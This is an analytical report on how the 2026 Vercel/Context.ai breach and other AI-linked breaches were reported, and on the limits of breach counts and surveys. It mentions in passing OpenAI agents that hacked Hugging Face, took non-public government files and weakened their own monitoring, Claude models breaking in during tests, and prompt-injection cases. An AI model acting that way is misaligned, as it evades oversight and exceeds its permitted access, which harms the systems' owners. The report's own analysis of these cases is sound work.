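Both versions of Trend Micro's article quote Rauch as saying that Vercel encrypts all stored environment variables, but both also state that Vercel did not encrypt the variables that customers had left unmarked. A table in each version attributes the second claim to Rauch, with the entry "No (according to Rauch)", although he had written the opposite. *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (Help Net Security, 2026) includes his full quotation. Vercel later wrote that the attacker had managed to "decrypt" the unmarked variables, which wouldn't have been necessary if Vercel had stored them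 as plain text.

The confusion about encryption may come from the word "sensitive". According to The Record's *Cloud platform Vercel says company breached through third-party AI tool*, Vercel wrote that it stores sensitive variables "in a manner that prevents them from being read". The Hacker News paraphrased this as "an encrypted manner", which could easily lead readers to infer that the other variables were not encrypted. RH-ISAC, which shares security information among retail and hospitality companies, calls the stolen values "unencrypted secrets" in *Vercel Discloses Unauthorized Access to Internal Systems; ShinyHunters Claims Responsibility*.

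This affects what other companies learn from the breach. Someone who believed that Vercel had stored the variables unencrypted might wrongly conclude that encryption would have stopped the attacker.

### The infected computer at Context.ai

The most repeated explanation for the original break-in comes from Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai*. Hudson Rock found that Lumma Stealer, an infostealer that criminals rent to one another, had infected a Context.ai employee's machine in February 2026. The machine's browser history included searches for cheats for the game Roblox, and criminals often hide malware in cheat downloads. The malware had stolen logins for Google Workspace, several developer services and Context.ai's support account.

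Hudson Rock's data is good evidence that the infection at Context.ai happened, but the link to the break-in is an inference. Hudson Rock had only one infection at the company on record, dated about a month before the incident, and called it "highly probable" that this was how the attackers got in. But its database contains only the stolen data it has collected, so it would not show an infection that Hudson Rock missed, a key someone published by mistake, or a password an employee typed into a fake website.

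The explanation also doesn't show how the intruder got into Context.ai's AWS environment. Hudson Rock's list of stolen logins doesn't include one for AWS, though the intruder could have found one elsewhere. The employee had opened the page listing the environment variables in Context.ai's own Vercel account, which may have included an AWS key. Nobody has published evidence of how the intruder got AWS access.

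Hudson Rock calls the employee's access to that page "Vercel Administrative Access", which is easy to misread. This access let the employee manage Context.ai's own project but gave no one access to Vercel's internal systems. Vercel and Context.ai both say the intruder reached those systems through a Vercel employee's Google account.

Context.ai didn't mention an infected employee in its April 19 statement. It revised the statement on April 21, and Help Net Security reported that day that the company still hadn't explained how the attackers first got in. Hackread's *Vercel Breach Linked to Context.ai, ShinyHunters Says It's Not Involved* also noted that Context.ai had not confirmed the infection.

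Rauch later gave the theory some indirect support. TechRadar's *Vercel identifies more accounts 'with evidence of prior compromise' exposed* quotes a post in which Rauch wrote that the attacker had been active beyond Context.ai and that threat intelligence pointed to malware distributed to find valuable tokens. His description fits an infostealer but doesn't identify the infected computer.

The infection is the best published explanation and may well be correct, but Trend Micro's label "CONFIRMED" is too strong. Trend Micro cites Hudson Rock, CyberScoop and Context.ai's bulletin. CyberScoop attributes the finding to Hudson Rock, and no known version of the bulletin supports it.

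### Claims that depend on one person's word

#### The sale post

On April 19, someone using the name of ShinyHunters, a well-known criminal group, offered Vercel's data for $2 million on BreachForums, a site where criminals trade stolen information. The seller claimed to have source code, databases, access keys and, according to Trend Micro, about 580 employee records. Vercel has confirmed that the attacker compromised some customers' variables, but its bulletin doesn't mention the sale.

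ShinyHunters denied involvement and called people using its name "fake, impersonators, and scammers" in a statement that Hackread reproduced. A criminal group's denial is weak evidence, though such a group would normally gain more from taking credit for a famous breach. CyberScoop reported that Google's Austin Larsen also thought the seller was "likely an imposter". The seller could still have had real data, even under a false name.

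Some writers left out these doubts. Hudson Rock itself named ShinyHunters as the attacker. The headline of AI Productivity's *Vercel Confirms Breach* adds "ShinyHunters Stole Employee Data", which makes it look as though Vercel had confirmed that too. The Record called the $2 million price a ransom demand, while Hackread reported that nobody had confirmed any demand made directly to Vercel.

#### Attackers "accelerated by AI"

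Rauch wrote that he "strongly" suspected AI had significantly accelerated the attackers, because they moved surprisingly fast and understood Vercel in depth. His suspicion concerns the attackers' use of AI, which is separate from the fact that Context.ai is an AI company.

Trend Micro listed evidence that would support the suspicion, such as searches faster than a person could make by hand, or an attacker who adjusted unusually smoothly after errors. It had no records of such activity, and it acknowledged that ordinary scripts could account for some of the speed. Yet in its summary of the breach it called Rauch's remark "an early, high-profile data point" on attackers' use of AI, though in April Rauch had only voiced a suspicion. Vercel's bulletin still cites the attacker's speed and knowledge as signs of sophistication, but doesn't mention AI.

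#### The leaked key

A Vercel customer reported that OpenAI had warned them on April 10 about a leaked API key, which they said existed only on Vercel. If that's right, a stolen key was exposed nine days before Vercel's first notice. But the customer may have forgotten about another copy.

Trend Micro was careful at first about a report that OpenAI had warned of an exposed key. It wrote that this was a single public report and didn't prove that Vercel knew of the breach on April 10. Further down, it called the same report "public evidence of credential abuse". But OpenAI typically sends such a warning when it finds a key in a public place, which doesn't show that anyone has used the key.

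### Why ten articles can be one source

ThreatCluster's *AI Office Suite* (2026), a page on a site that automatically groups security news, links 65 articles to the Vercel breach. The Hacker News listed analyses by ten security companies. Most of the details about the intrusion come from Vercel, Context.ai and Hudson Rock, although the amount of coverage makes the story seem well established.

Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that Hudson Rock matched the wrong infection to the break-in. If ten articles repeat the match, the chance is still one in five, because all ten will be wrong if Hudson Rock is. If two investigators instead worked separately from different evidence, and each had a one-in-five chance of being wrong, both would be wrong only about one time in 25.

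Writers often lose track of where a claim came from and what its evidence shows. PebbleFlow's *A Roblox cheat, a month of silence, and an enterprise OAuth breach* (2026) calls Hudson Rock's theory "consensus reporting" because Trend Micro, The Hacker News and others had repeated it. One of those others, OX Security, credits Hudson Rock for the findings. The Record wrote that "multiple" research companies had traced the infection, but named only Hudson Rock. Gurucul, another security company, rated its confidence in the infection as "High" and illustrated the rating with a screenshot of the infection, which can't show how the intruder entered AWS.

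RH-ISAC made a more serious mistake by attributing the Roblox story to "an official statement from Vercel". Vercel's bulletin contains nothing about Roblox or Lumma Stealer. A member company reading RH-ISAC's notice would have thought that a victim had confirmed the story, when it was an outside firm's inference.

An article can add its own evidence. Help Net Security reported that Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security had matched an application identifier published by Vercel to a browser extension from Context.ai. Anyone with the extension's old listing could check the match. PyPI's own timing of the March attack on LiteLLM also provided a check on the company's account.

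For the infection at Context.ai, the missing evidence would be a forensic finding from CrowdStrike or Context.ai, such as a record that someone used one of the stolen logins to reach the AWS environment.

### Details that appear along the way

Hudson Rock did not specify who owned the infected machine. PebbleFlow describes it as the employee's "personal laptop", Tech Jack Solutions (2026) calls it an "unmanaged personal device", and Borecraft (2026) places the download on a "work machine". The difference would matter to a security manager deciding whether to keep personal computers away from company accounts or restrict what employees can install at work. Tech Jack Solutions also suggests phishing as the likely cause of the infection, although Hudson Rock's evidence points to game cheats.

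These pages, and those in the next few paragraphs, are useful here only as specimens. They are not evidence about the breach.

According to a Machine Herald (2026) article bylined to an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, the infection itself gave the thief access to Context.ai's AWS environment and its OAuth tokens. The article cites CyberScoop, which had described the infection in one paragraph and Context.ai's account of the AWS intrusion in another, with no proof that the two were connected. The error was easy to make because CyberScoop's later paragraph called the AWS intrusion "that breach", as if the two were one event.

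The same account, citing Help Net Security, says that Context.ai removed a "compromised" browser extension. Help Net Security had quoted Blasco, who wrote only that "they" removed it. The Hacker News, also relying on Blasco, wrote that Google removed it. The two accounts name different companies because Blasco's "they" was ambiguous, and the word "compromised" was added without any new evidence.

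Other pages contain dates and numbers that don't match the primary accounts:

- Rankiteo's *Vercel and Context.ai* dates Vercel's disclosure to April 20, a day late.
- Cybersecurity Hub has the malware copying passwords "over two months". That resembles the time between the infection and Vercel's disclosure, but Hudson Rock never reported how long the malware ran.
- Cybersecurity Hub also lists "Customer data across hundreds of organisations". Vercel had written that the compromise of Context.ai's application potentially affected "hundreds of users across many organizations", so the number has moved from users to organisations.

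*Vercel Finds More Compromised Accounts in Context.ai-Linked Breach* calls Context.ai a coding assistant and credits the discovery to researchers who noticed suspicious activity in its code repositories. Neither Vercel's statement nor Context.ai's supports these claims. Similar details appear in accounts of many other breaches, which may be how they got into this article.

A label can mislead even when the facts are roughly right. *Vercel Breach via Compromised AI Tool Exposes Crypto Projects to Security Risks* (2026) is an entry in an incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Its AI-generated explanation describes the AI system's role as "pivotal" because the system was the way in. The attacker did get in through Context.ai's product, but needed its stored tokens, not its AI. The OECD marks the text as AI-generated, which at least warns the reader.

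People make the same kinds of mistakes, as RH-ISAC's notice and Trend Micro's first version show. Hackread correctly reported that Context.ai hadn't confirmed the infection, but wrongly said the attackers had taken over a Context.ai employee's Google account. The account belonged to a Vercel employee. Each claim is therefore worth checking separately, even in an otherwise careful article.

### When a company changes its own account

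Vercel's bulletin lists its updates by date but doesn't show the old wording. This caused trouble in late April, when Vercel reported finding more compromised accounts. TechYes' *Vercel says some customer data stolen before the breach* (2026) preserves the earlier text, which described accounts "with evidence of prior compromise" from before the incident, possibly through malware or deception. Readers could take this to mean that Vercel had been breached before, and TechYes did describe "an earlier incident".

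Vercel has since replaced that wording and now writes that those compromises don't appear to be evidence of an earlier Vercel incident. In its list of updates, Vercel describes the April 23 update only as a further clarification. A day later, Apostol (2026), in *Vercel Investigation Discovers More Compromised Accounts in Context.ai Breach*, still had "a Separate, Prior Breach" in the headline, though the article quoted some of the new wording.

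LiteLLM replaced its early status updates with a new account two days after its malicious release of October 21. Wang warned that some "assumptions and beliefs" in the updates had proved inaccurate or incomplete, and called the new account "the canonical source of truth". A single account to cite is helpful, but the warning doesn't list the mistakes, so a reporter who had used the updates would have to compare them with the new account to find out what to correct.

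Even an exact quotation from a company's page may no longer match the page if it changes later. The safest practice is to record the date the company published the words and keep a copy.

### Demonstrations retold as attacks

For its 2025 Supabase demonstration, General Analysis set up its own support system and filled it with dummy data. Some later lists of agent breaches describe attackers stealing tokens through Supabase support tickets, as though this had happened to a real company.

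A demonstration is easily mistaken for a real breach. Researchers often write one up as a story about an attacker and a victim, and may say only once that it was a test. If a summary leaves that out, the rest reads like a breach. A reader can usually tell the difference by checking the original for an organisation that lost something. The original account of the Supabase case doesn't describe one.

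### What each party wants

Victims have the best evidence about a breach, but also the strongest reason to present it favorably. Context.ai's statement opened by describing an incident "that we detected and stopped", and only later acknowledged that the thief had taken the OAuth tokens before the company shut the environment down. Vercel called its attacker "highly sophisticated", which may be true but also makes the breach seem harder to prevent. Still, a company takes a legal risk if it publishes something false about its own systems, so its specific admissions deserve more trust than its general descriptions of the attack.

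Some incident accounts come from companies that are also promoting their own products. Hudson Rock wrote that prompt action on the infection could have "completely prevented" the attack, and ended its report with an invitation to book a demonstration. It had held the stolen data for over a month, and its report doesn't mention any attempt to warn Context.ai. PebbleFlow, which sells a competing AI workspace, wrote on April 22 that Context.ai had given no timeline for notifying the remaining affected users. PebbleFlow left out Context.ai's April 19 statement that it had immediately worked to inform all affected customers.

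Hudson Rock probably looked for the infection because finding infections is its business, and nobody else had published that evidence. A commercial interest doesn't make a finding false, but it is a good reason to separate what a company observed from what it concludes about the need for its product.

Criminals selling stolen data and litigants trying to win a case both have reasons to exaggerate. A famous victim and a long list of stolen goods can help a criminal get a higher price. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the Hugging Face break-in as one of "80 Alleged Security Incidents" in its full headline, but the state's figure counts the times OpenAI allegedly lost control of its agents, which is different from counting security incidents.

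OpenAI's replies need the same caution, because they are also one party's position. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that the company called an earlier lawsuit over the break-in "without merit". Lawsuits can eventually produce better evidence than any notice, because a court can order a company to hand over documents, but a newly filed complaint hasn't been through that process.

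### The case for publishing early

Early accounts are useful despite their many errors, because customers may have to act before an investigation is finished. Vercel closed its incident on October 16, almost six months after its first notice, and its customers couldn't have waited that long to replace their keys.

Early publication also helped other companies investigate. On the first day, Vercel published the compromised application's identifier so they could check whether their employees had used it. Trend Micro's first version had the wrong year, but its main advice, to replace every variable that might have been exposed, was right in both versions.

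So a fast report can be very useful even when much of its story is wrong. A reasonable suspicion is enough to justify telling readers to replace a key, because replacing one unnecessarily does little harm. Naming a culprit or giving a date needs more evidence, and readers lose little by waiting for it. Trend Micro would have done less damage by leaving the early dates blank. WorkOS, whose first notice wrongly suggested a criminal attack, could have warned its customers without discussing who attacks companies.

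### Six claims about the Vercel breach

In the table below, a source is direct if it had evidence for the claim itself, and a claim has independent support if someone else reached it from different evidence. All dates are in 2026.

| Claim | Source | Directness | Independent support | Last revised | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker read customer variables not marked as sensitive | Vercel | Direct, from its own logs | None published | April 23; incident closed October 16 | Confirmed by the victim |
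| The attacker entered through a token stolen from Context.ai | Vercel and Context.ai | Each had evidence for part of it | Partial, since Context.ai relied on Vercel's information | April 21 (Context.ai); April 23 (Vercel) | Very likely |
| Lumma Stealer gave the attacker the first access to Context.ai | Hudson Rock | Direct for the infection, inferred for the break-in | None, despite many repetitions | April 20, when published | Plausible but unconfirmed |
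| A customer's key had leaked by April 10 | One customer, through Trend Micro | Direct for OpenAI's warning, but not for how the key leaked | None | April 19, when posted | Possible |
| AI accelerated the attackers | Rauch, through Help Net Security | Inferred from speed and knowledge | None | April 19, when posted | Suspicion only |
| ShinyHunters carried out the attack | The seller, through Hackread | An anonymous claim | None; the group denied it | April 19, when posted; later removed | Probably false |

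## What incident counts and surveys can show

Counting published accounts of breaches would not show how common such breaches are, even if every account were accurate, because many breaches never become public and the people who collect incidents count different things. Surveys can include unpublished breaches, but the most quoted survey on AI covers only organisations that had already had a breach.

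### Which breaches become public

Breach counts include only the breaches that somebody noticed. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, based on interviews at 600 organisations, found that security teams and their tools discovered half of the breaches. Outsiders such as researchers and police discovered another 31%, and the attackers revealed the remaining 19%. At least two of the break-ins by Claude models during Anthropic's tests would probably have gone unnoticed if Anthropic hadn't searched its own records.

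Breaches also take time to notice, an average of 181 days in IBM's study, so a count of breaches from the past six months is probably far from complete.

Public counts are likely to include too much ransomware and too little LLMjacking, which is the use of stolen keys to run AI models. Ransomware attackers often threaten to publish the data they steal, while LLMjackers want to keep the key's owner from noticing. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* acknowledges that ransomware may be overrepresented in its own data because so many examples are available.

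Press interest also affects which incidents become public, and smaller companies get fewer questions from reporters. The *AI Security Incident Tracker* from PointGuard AI, which sells AI security, notes that Google disclosed Gemini's May 2026 break-ins only after reporters asked about them. In another case, an OpenAI agent took non-public files from an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, and notification took 84 days.

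Laws require organisations to disclose some incidents. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must notify its regulator within 72 hours of learning of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. US state breach laws also mostly cover personal data. A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires companies listed in the US to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors.

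These rules leave out much of what attackers take through AI tools. A stolen API key is not usually personal data, and a $100,000 bill for someone else's use of a model is unlikely to be material to a large company.

Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to report severe security incidents and any flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours to a national response team and the EU's cyber security agency. These reports are not public, but manufacturers must inform affected users. The Act does not cover most services that run entirely on a supplier's own servers.

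The Act's reporting duty began a few weeks before the October breaches at LiteLLM and other AI platforms. The duty may not have prompted those disclosures, but a new duty can raise the number of published incidents even if attackers do nothing differently. Looser rules can have the opposite effect. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that the GDPR require organizations to notify regulators only of high-risk breaches, which would reduce notifications without making anyone safer. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026) warns that comparisons between industries have the same weakness, because some industries face stricter reporting rules than others.

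### What one entry stands for

The main collections differ in what they accept and in what they count as one entry.

| Collection | What gets in | What one entry is |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Reports, mostly news articles, of harm or near-harm allegedly involving AI | An event, with the articles about it |
| OECD's incident monitor | News articles that software classifies as AI incidents or hazards | A group of articles about one event |
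| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Incidents that organisations submit, shared anonymously with members | A submitted incident |
| CISA's catalogue | Flaws that attackers have used or tried to use | A flaw |
| PointGuard AI's tracker | Breaches, flaws, demonstrations and misbehaving agents | A row written by the company |
| Verizon's report | Confirmed security incidents with enough detail to classify | An incident or breach |
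| IBM's report | Organisations that had a medium-sized breach | An organisation |

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor depend heavily on journalists, so an event that attracts no coverage is unlikely to appear in either. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, can collect incidents that companies would never publish, but outsiders can't check those reports.

According to Verizon, CISA's catalogue contained 1,526 flaws in February 2026, and Verizon's research partner had detected exploitation of 991 of them over the previous 12 months. One flaw may have thousands of victims or none, and the catalogue leaves out attacks that need no software flaw. For example, the Drift thief used valid tokens, so there was no Salesforce flaw for CISA to list.

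PointGuard AI's tracker shows what happens when demonstrations and breaches share a list. Of its eight entries dated August 2026, seven describe demonstrations or flaws with no known victim, and only one, about a Meta model, involves a real break-in. Its six October entries, which run to the 21st, include two confirmed breaches, at LiteLLM and OpenCode. The other four are:

- a researcher's test against ChatGPT
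- malware that steals logins from coding assistants
- a Langflow flaw under attack
- two OpenAI agents that weakened their own monitoring

The severity scores don't separate demonstrations from real breaches either. A set of demonstrations against AI browsers scored 7.3, while the theft of real customers' keys from OpenCode scored 7.1.

Even for confirmed events, the number of rows in the tracker is a poor measure of the number of incidents. The tracker has one row for the four Claude incidents but appears to have two for the March attack on LiteLLM. It is useful for finding cases, but a monthly plot of its rows would mostly show what the company chose to write about.

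### What Verizon's 22,000 breaches leave out

Verizon, a US telecommunications company, has one of the largest collections of breach records. Its 2026 report covers more than 22,000 breaches from November 2024 to October 2025, supplied by almost a hundred contributors, including investigators, police forces and insurers. The report counts an incident as a breach only if someone confirmed that data reached an unauthorised party. This test is stricter than IBM's, which includes data "potentially put at risk".

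Verizon is unusually open about the limits of its data. According to an appendix, the report's percentages describe only organisations that had a breach, detected it, and either reported it or had someone else report it. The margin of error for breaches, 0.9 percentage points, covers only random sampling error and doesn't account for the kinds of breach that contributors never see. The record number of breaches doesn't show that breaches are becoming more common, because Verizon added contributors and collected more data in bulk from large extortion campaigns.

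The finding closest to the cases at Vercel, Salesloft Drift and Klue is that third parties were involved in 48% of breaches, up 60% from the previous year. *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Munera, 2026) explains that this category includes attacks through a supplier's software, thefts of data a supplier hosts, and intrusions through a supplier's connection to its customer. The Drift campaign combined the last two. The 48% figure covers suppliers of every kind, so it doesn't measure how many breaches began with an AI product.

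Verizon's headline findings on AI measure its use by attackers and employees rather than breaches through AI tools. Munera notes that the finding on attackers rests on 793 users whom Anthropic had penalised for misusing Claude. It therefore leaves out attackers who used other models or whom Anthropic didn't catch. The finding on employees is that 45% regularly use AI on company devices, up from 15% a year earlier. Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), describes the 45% as use of unapproved AI, but according to the report, the figure includes both authorised and unauthorised use.

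### Why 97% is not a measure of risk

When asked directly about breaches of AI models and applications for IBM's 2025 study, 13% of organisations reported one, and 97% of those lacked proper AI access controls. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducted the interviews, and IBM, which sells security products, paid for and analysed the research. IBM (2025) put both numbers in the headline of its press release and added that ungoverned AI systems are "more likely to be breached".

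All 600 organisations in the study had suffered some kind of breach between March 2024 and February 2025. The 13% is therefore a share of organisations with breaches, about 78 of them, and the share among all organisations must be lower. About 76 of the 78 lacked AI access controls. To learn whether the missing controls made a breach more likely, one would also need the right-hand column of this table:

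| | Had an AI-related breach | Had no breach |
|---|---|---|
| Lacked AI access controls | About 76 | Not studied |
| Had AI access controls | About 2 | Not studied |

Even if 97% of breached organisations lacked controls, we can't tell whether organisations with controls were breached less often unless we also know how many unbreached organisations lacked them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 organisations had an AI-related breach, 97 of them without controls, and 10,000 had no breach. If 9,700 of the 10,000 also lacked controls, the risk was just under 1% with or without them, and the 97% reflects only how few organisations had controls. If 5,000 of the 10,000 lacked them, the risk was about 1.9% without controls and 0.06% with them, roughly 32 times lower.

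A recent breach may also influence whether an organisation says its controls were "proper", because the breach gives it good reason to think they weren't.

#### The 2026 edition

Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) examines the next edition, which covers 602 organisations with breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. Of these, 21% had an AI-related breach, and 92% of that group lacked proper AI access controls. Across the whole sample, only 40% of organisations used access controls on their AI models and data.

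If the two questions measured the same thing, they allow a rough comparison. Of the organisations that reported an AI-related breach, 92% lacked controls, compared with about 51% of those that didn't report one. About 32% of organisations without controls reported an AI-related breach, compared with about 4% of those with controls.

This is much better evidence for access controls than the 97%, and it would be surprising if the controls didn't help at all. But the questions may not measure the same thing, since an organisation could use some controls without having "proper" ones. Organisations with controls may also have had better security in general. The comparison only includes organisations that had a breach of some kind, so it can't show the risk for an ordinary company.

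The rise from 13% to 21% is also uncertain. In 2025, another 8% of organisations were unsure whether their breach had involved an AI security incident. If all of them had answered yes, the 2025 figure would have been 21%. The two editions studied different organisations, and IBM states that margins of error can't be applied to its data because the sampling wasn't scientific. IBM believes the sample over-represents organisations with mature security programmes.

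#### What respondents meant by an AI breach

The survey answers depend on how respondents classified their own organisation's breach. In 2025, 17% of the organisations reporting an AI-related breach (about 13) said it involved prompt injection. Public accounts from that period include hardly any confirmed breaches of this kind, and even at Cline in 2026 the evidence was circumstantial. Perhaps a dozen companies had such breaches and didn't disclose them. Some may also have used the term loosely, and the published results aren't detailed enough to tell.

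At least one summary figure seems to come from adding percentages that overlap. IBM reports that 60% of AI-related incidents led to compromised data. The detailed results give 31% for unauthorised access to sensitive data and 29% for loss of data integrity, which add up to 60%. Respondents could choose more than one answer, so if IBM added these two figures, it counted some organisations twice.

The study also leaves out some breaches that AI tools make possible, because its 2025 sample included only breaches of 2,960 to 113,620 records. It would probably exclude a theft of three API keys that led to a million-dollar bill, as well as a theft of ten million customer records.

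### How many breaches are "AI-linked"?

The number of AI breaches depends on how broadly the term is defined. In the narrow sense, it covers only breaches that depended on a model following an attacker's instructions or acting without any, while in the broad sense it covers any breach involving an AI product, key or agent. The table sorts ten breaches by the part AI played in them.

| Breach | AI's part in it | Narrow | Broad |
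|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | Chat agent's supplier stored the stolen tokens | No | Yes |
| Nx, 2025 | Malware also tried to use victims' AI assistants | No | Yes |
| Cline, 2026 | Probably followed planted instructions | Probably | Yes |
| Vercel, 2026 | AI product's supplier stored the stolen token | No | Yes |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Agents were the intruders | Yes | Yes |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Agent platform held a powerful token | No | Yes |
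| OpenCode, 2026 | Stored AI keys | No | Yes |
| Northflank, 2026 | Stored secrets included AI keys | No | Yes |
| WorkOS, 2026 | Agent was the intruder | Yes | Yes |
| Trigger.dev, 2026 | None established | No | Doubtful |

The narrow total is two breaches, or three if Cline is included. The broad total is nine, or ten if the Trigger.dev breach is included because Arghire's headline called it AI-linked. These ten breaches are not a random sample, so the totals can't be used to estimate proportions among all breaches. But a writer could triple the number of "AI-linked" breaches by using the broad definition instead of the narrow one.

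Arghire's use of the label is broader still, because it also covers attacks in which the attackers used AI tools. In IBM's 2025 figures, besides the 13% of organisations with a breach of an AI model or application, 20% had a breach involving AI that employees used without approval, and attackers used AI in 16% of breaches. Counting all three groups as "AI-linked" would put the share of breaches between 20% and 49%, depending on how much the groups overlap.

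Writers also disagree about the 2026 figure for attackers' use of AI. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) gives it as one in four data breaches, while Emerging Europe gives it as one in four organisations that had a malicious attack. Malicious attacks caused only about half of the breaches in the 2025 study. If that was still true in 2026, Emerging Europe's version would mean that attackers used AI in about one in eight breaches. The reported 56% increase since 2025 might then come from comparing a share of malicious attacks with a share of all breaches.

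The narrow meaning is better for deciding whether AI has created a new kind of security problem, while the broad one is more useful to a company listing the products that hold its credentials. Many breaches under the broad meaning have ordinary remedies. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) traces many AI-related breaches to familiar causes, such as compromised connections to other software and badly configured cloud services.

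### From 49,000 downloads to confirmed victims

Counts of victims vary even for a single attack. According to Martin, LiteLLM's malicious release of October 2026 "is believed to have hit tens of thousands of users". The number behind this appears to be Wiz's count of downloads, but the attack has at least four totals:

- **Downloads:** about 49,000.
- **Machines that ran the malware:** unknown.
- **Machines that lost credentials:** unknown, but more than zero, because the attacker was soon testing stolen credentials.
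- **Organisations that had publicly confirmed a breach by October 26:** none.

Automated systems download the same package repeatedly, so 49,000 downloads could represent far fewer companies. If a typical company's systems downloaded the package a hypothetical 200 times, the total would represent only 245 companies. The download figure could also miss some victims, because the attacker published container images too.

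The last total is almost certainly too low. A company may not have discovered the theft yet, may have replaced its keys and seen no reason to announce the theft, or may have had no legal duty to disclose it. The number of victims is somewhere between a few and many thousands, and the public evidence doesn't narrow it much further.

### More reports and a lower rate

Suppose companies connect 10,000 AI tools to their systems in one year and 40,000 the next. The numbers in this table are invented.

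| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Connected AI tools | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Breaches through those tools | 50 | 100 |
| Share that become public | 50% | 75% |
| Public reports | 25 | 75 |
| Breaches per 1,000 tools | 5 | 2.5 |

A newspaper could correctly report that known breaches had tripled even if the actual number had only doubled and the chance that any particular tool led to a breach had halved. A regulator or an insurer would then have twice as many breaches to deal with, but a company deciding whether to connect one more tool would face half the risk it did before.

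The share of organisations in IBM's samples with an AI-related breach grew by about 60% between the 2025 and 2026 editions of its report, while Verizon found that the share of employees who regularly use AI tripled in a year. If the use of connected AI tools grew nearly as fast as regular AI use, breaches per tool could have fallen. But the two studies cover different organisations and periods, and regular AI use includes the use of chatbots that aren't connected to other systems.

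The companies that issue the tokens, such as Google, GitHub and Salesforce, could supply much of the missing data. They should be able to count how many accounts have connected an outside AI tool, and how many of those connections they cut off because someone had stolen a token. Even yearly totals would let researchers estimate a rate of token theft, though only for thefts that somebody noticed.
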